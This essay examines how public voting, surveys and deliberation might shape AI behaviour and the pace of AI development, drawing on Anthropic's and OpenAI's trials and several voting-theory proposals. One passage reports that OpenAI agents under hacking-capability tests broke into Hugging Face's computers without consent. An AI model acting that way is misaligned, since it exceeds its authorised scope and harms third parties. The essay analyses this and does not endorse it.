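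1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.
2. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to begin with. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.
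3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and irrelevant ones, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and trained a model on the result.

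Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. If 86% of each group agrees with another statement, its score is 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify, although the first has more supporters overall.

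*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. This is true, but a statement could reach the cut-off only if roughly 72% of each group agreed with it. The greater weakness is that this requirement protects only the groups the software finds. If blind participants are scattered across both groups, a statement that most of them reject can still score very well.

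Huang and colleagues compared the model with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. But they did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any particular principle. The lower bias is welcome, but it could be a side effect of the constitution's wording.

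The researchers decided everything that the participants didn't decide by voting, including whom to recruit, which statements to drop and where to put the cut-off. They published these choices along with the anonymised data, so other people can dispute them. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. An assistant that can send email could, so the question is now a serious one.

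The vote didn't bind Anthropic. The company trained a model on the public's principles for research but kept its own constitution for Claude. It did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, according to its 2024 model card for Claude 3.

### OpenAI asks for rankings

OpenAI compared its existing rules with public opinion instead of asking people to write new ones. By the time it published a new version of its Model Spec in February 2025, it had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with roughly a third of participants living in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, but didn't review the Model Spec itself.

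To find out whether people agreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a model use it to rank the same answers. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If OpenAI was comparing answers in pairs, random rankings would agree half the time. The average would also be the same whether everyone disagreed with the Spec a fifth of the time or a fifth of people always disagreed with it. And OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

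OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. A researcher read people's explanations and proposed some changes, and a reasoning model proposed others. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want an assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference that the model missed. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

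One reason OpenAI gives for reviewing the proposals itself is that participants judged individual answers without considering wider effects. Someone might like a persuasive political message without thinking about a campaign sending a million of them, or accept an erotic story without thinking about children. People may not want what they choose for themselves to become a rule for everyone, and OpenAI used its own judgement to account for this. It could also have told participants about the risks and then asked them what the rule should be for everyone.

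OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a lot to expect from a survey of English readers whose results the company may set aside, but the survey is much more convincing as a way to find mistakes in the Spec.

### Lying, and choosing who gets asked

Participants in either trial had little to gain from lying, since the companies could ignore the result. If a vote were binding, people would have more reason to vote tactically, misreporting their rankings to get a result they like better. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that this can sometimes work under any voting rule that accepts all rankings, always picks one winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win. The only exception is a rule that makes one person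 a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

The nine residents who ranked three rules for the hospital queue show how voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. When the city counts first choices, "sickest first" wins with four votes, "greatest expected benefit first" gets three, and "longest wait first" gets two. The two residents who favour "longest wait first" like "sickest first" least. If they instead rank "greatest expected benefit first" at the top, it wins by five votes to four, and they avoid the result they wanted least.

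To gain by lying, people need to know roughly how others will vote, so the theorem doesn't show that they will lie often. A city can avoid the problem by offering only two options, or by using the median when people are choosing a number.

Tactical voting is a small part of what worries Seth Baum, who identified the three choices a designer has to make before combining people's views. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that each choice gives someone an opportunity to fix the result:

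| Choice | How someone could abuse it | What the two companies chose |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views count | Include only allies, or keep opponents from voting | Americans who had heard of generative AI; people who read English |
| How to measure them | Ask loaded questions, or spread disinformation beforehand | 21 opening statements; prompts that OpenAI selected |
| How to combine them | Draw the groups to suit one side, as in gerrymandering | A score across two groups; an internal review |

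Nothing suggests that either company was trying to rig its trial, but Baum argues that a dishonest designer could make equally respectable choices. Because there are several defensible ways to decide who counts, the designer could work out which one gives the answer she wants and then defend it on principle.

People outside the company can interfere too. Baum imagines a country that loses the race to build a very powerful AI system designed to follow the values of everyone alive. The country could still get its way by killing people who disagree with it. Past violence also skews the result, even if nobody intended that effect. Baum suggests that a survey of humanity's values would give more weight to nature and future generations if colonisers had not killed so many Indigenous people. And if AI systems themselves ever counted as members of society, someone could win a vote by making many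 copies of a system that agrees with them.

Some attempts to change the result are acceptable. The campaign for women's suffrage changed whose views counted, and teaching ethics changes what people think. Baum argues that separating good influence from bad needs a standard that doesn't itself come from society's combined values, because the influence has already changed those values. This is a serious objection to asking the public as a way of avoiding moral judgements. A company can still make abuse harder by letting an outside body choose the participants and the questions, and by publishing the counting rule before anyone votes.

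### From individual consent to society's consent

A company may not need to know which behaviour the public likes best. It could find out which behaviours the public would accept and choose among those. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose a way to derive society's consent from that of individuals. Each person ranks the options and also says which of them are acceptable. Suppose ten residents consider four rules for the hospital queue, including a new one, "sickest first, with a maximum wait" (here "maximum wait" for short):

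| Residents | Ranking, from best to worst | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Greatest benefit, maximum wait, sickest first, longest wait | Greatest benefit, maximum wait, sickest first |
| 3, all disabled | Maximum wait, longest wait, sickest first, greatest benefit | Maximum wait, longest wait |

The three disabled residents put "greatest benefit" last because they expect it to favour patients with more years of healthy life ahead. An option has to pass three tests:

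1. **Enough people accept it.** If the city requires half, "longest wait" fails, because only three residents accept it.
2. **No minority has a strong enough claim to block it.** A group that finds an option unacceptable can block it if the group's size, divided by the number of people who accept the option, is greater than the share of options that the group doesn't unanimously prefer to it. For "greatest benefit", the first number is 3/7, or 0.43. The three residents prefer every other option, which leaves only "greatest benefit" itself, or 1/4. Since 0.43 is more than 0.25, they can block it. They also reject "sickest first", but they prefer only two options to it, which leaves 2/4. Since 0.43 is less than 0.5, they can't block that one.
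3. **Nothing is clearly better.** Everyone accepts "maximum wait", so "sickest first", which three people reject, drops out. If no option had everyone's acceptance, Dong and colleagues would compare the remaining options in pairs, taking account of who finds each acceptable.

Only "maximum wait" has society's consent. An ordinary majority vote would have let the hospital adopt "greatest benefit" over the objections of the people that option threatens most. Other cases may end with none of the options passing, or with several passing, in which case somebody else chooses between them.

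Dong and colleagues applied their tests to 319 cases from a dataset called CoVal, in which people had ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. When majority acceptance was the only requirement, an answer passed in 50 cases even though a minority had a proportionate claim to block it. When a basic minority veto was the only requirement, an answer passed in 52 cases even though fewer than half accepted it. 175 cases had at least one answer that nobody marked as unacceptable, but marking was optional, so some people may have objected to an answer without marking it.

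The minority's protection depends on the list of options. Suppose an official adds "highest bidder first" and "alphabetical order", and the three disabled residents like both even less than "greatest benefit". They now prefer only three of the six options to "greatest benefit", which leaves half. Since 0.43 is less than 0.5, they have lost their veto, although nobody has changed their mind about anything. (In this example "greatest benefit" would still fail the third test, because everyone accepts "maximum wait".)

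Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer honestly. A veto for people who object strongly is valuable, but it gives others a reason to exaggerate their objections. Suppose only two of the ten residents reject "greatest benefit" and rank it last. They can't block it, because 2/8 doesn't exceed the limit of 1/4. If a third resident, who could live with the rule but prefers another, also called it unacceptable and ranked it last, the three could block it.

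### Permission for each use

Consent to how a triage system ranks patients doesn't imply that the hospital should use one at all. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), public decisions begin before anybody has built the system. The authors want each use of AI to have its own authorisation from everyone it affects, and they exclude the company that builds the system from the voters because it already has so much control. For the hospital, the process could go like this:

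1. Residents decide whether they would accept an AI system in the queue under any conditions. They may conclude that the hospital needs more nurses instead.
2. If they would, they choose a few things to measure, such as missed emergencies, the longest wait and the difference between disabled and other patients. A voting rule that picks several winners can make sure that each large group gets a measure it cares about.
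3. They set a limit for each measure. Suppose five residents would tolerate at most 1, 2, 3, 5 and 14 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients. The average is 5, but the resident who said 14 could raise it to 10 by saying 39. The median is 3 whichever number he gives, so he gains nothing by exaggerating.
4. The company builds and tests the system.
5. Residents, or people who represent them, decide whether it has met the limits, since test results can be ambiguous.

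If the hospital later wants to use the same system to decide which patients to send home, it has to ask again. The rule is sensible because a resident may trust software to detect a heart attack but not to judge whether an elderly patient can manage the stairs at home.

Setting each limit separately can produce a combination that no system could meet. A system that hardly ever misses an emergency will probably raise many false alarms, which make other patients wait longer. Bachmann and colleagues say choosing the measures and limits together, with guarantees of fairness, is an open problem. Their scheme also couldn't cover every use of a general assistant, since nobody could hold a vote before each new kind of request. It is most useful where people can't opt out, as in the hospital queue.

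Bachmann and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether public input improves a system. Neither company's trial checked this directly. The developer would compare how the system behaves with and without the input. If everyone prefers its behavior without the input, something has gone wrong in translating the vote into the model's behavior.

### Agreement that an AI finds

Public meetings are slow, and AI systems can now do some of the work involved. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes the written opinions of people in a small group, drafts statements for the whole group and predicts how much each member will like them. Other researchers have used long interviews to build simulations of individual people, with a reported accuracy of 85%. A company could be tempted to use such simulations instead of holding a vote.

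Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think such tools could help people discover that they agree more than they expected. But they call binding use of the results "profoundly disempowering". Nobody can verify that a language model gave each person's words equal attention, whereas everyone can understand how an election counts their vote. Citizens can also question a politician about a bad decision and vote her out, but they can't hold a model to account in that way. And people might stop arguing with a system they believed was cleverer than them.

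Their deeper objection is that there is no collective will to detect, however good the instrument. The three groups who disagreed about releasing a model have different rankings and share no common one, so any summary of what they "really" want as a whole would add something that isn't in their rankings. Claiming to know the collective will could also be dangerous, because a government that claimed to know it exactly could treat its opponents as mistaken about their own wishes. The same objection applies, less strongly, to a company that describes its constitution as the public's.

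Defenders of public procedures respond to many of these worries by proposing that people deliberate before they vote. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers questions, studies the subject, discusses it in small groups and answers again. A citizens' assembly also writes recommendations, sometimes after months of weekend meetings. Nelson argues in Issues in Science and Technology that opinions formed this way change more slowly than answers to an ordinary poll. Deliberation would also have helped with OpenAI's difficulty, because participants could have heard about mass persuasion before ranking a persuasive message.

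Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8% to 13% of those invited to a citizens' assembly accept, and those who do may be unrepresentative. The organisers choose the experts and frame the question, so Baum's concerns apply to them too. Members may also agree with one another because they have become friends. The rest of the public, which hasn't studied triage as the members have, may not see the result as its own. The Cambridge residents who reviewed DNA research in 1976 largely avoided that last problem because they advised an elected council, which made the decision.

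### Who decides how fast to build

Anthropic's participants voted on how a chatbot should behave, and OpenAI's participants ranked a chatbot's answers. In these trials, neither company asked participants whether it should train a more powerful model or how soon. Bachmann and colleagues' procedure is the only one above that includes a decision about whether to build a system, and that decision concerns one use at a time.

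The pace of AI development is an entirely collective decision. Someone whose assistant won't order meat can switch to another assistant, but can't opt out of living in a world with very powerful AI systems. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking abilities when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had never agreed to take part in the test.

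In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused again in September. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), the company said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These were probably good decisions, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough and when to start again.

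Proposals to slow the whole industry have also come from the people who run it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The public could express support or opposition but had no vote on the proposals or on Anthropic's commitment.

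*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a White House accord on "super intelligence" that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Because Americans elected Trump, it has more democratic backing than a company's own policy. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas Cambridge's council could fine a laboratory that broke its rules.

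Companies have a good argument for keeping some of this power. They usually see a danger first, and they can stop a training run within hours, while a parliament might take months. A public vote in one country also wouldn't bind companies in another. But speed matters much less for restarting a run than for stopping one. And although experts can better estimate the chance of a disaster, they have no special authority to say what chance everyone else should accept.

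If Revel and Pénigaud are right that binding decisions need someone whom citizens can question and remove, legislatures are the obvious bodies to make them, with advice from experts and perhaps from citizens' assemblies. Nelson also regards democratic governments as the main institutions for acting on public values. One of his examples is a Texas law against developing AI systems for discriminatory purposes, which limits what companies may build but not how fast. A legislature could adapt Bachmann and colleagues' method by setting limits before a large training run begins and having an independent body judge whether the company has stayed within them. The company could still stop a dangerous run without permission, but would need permission to resume.
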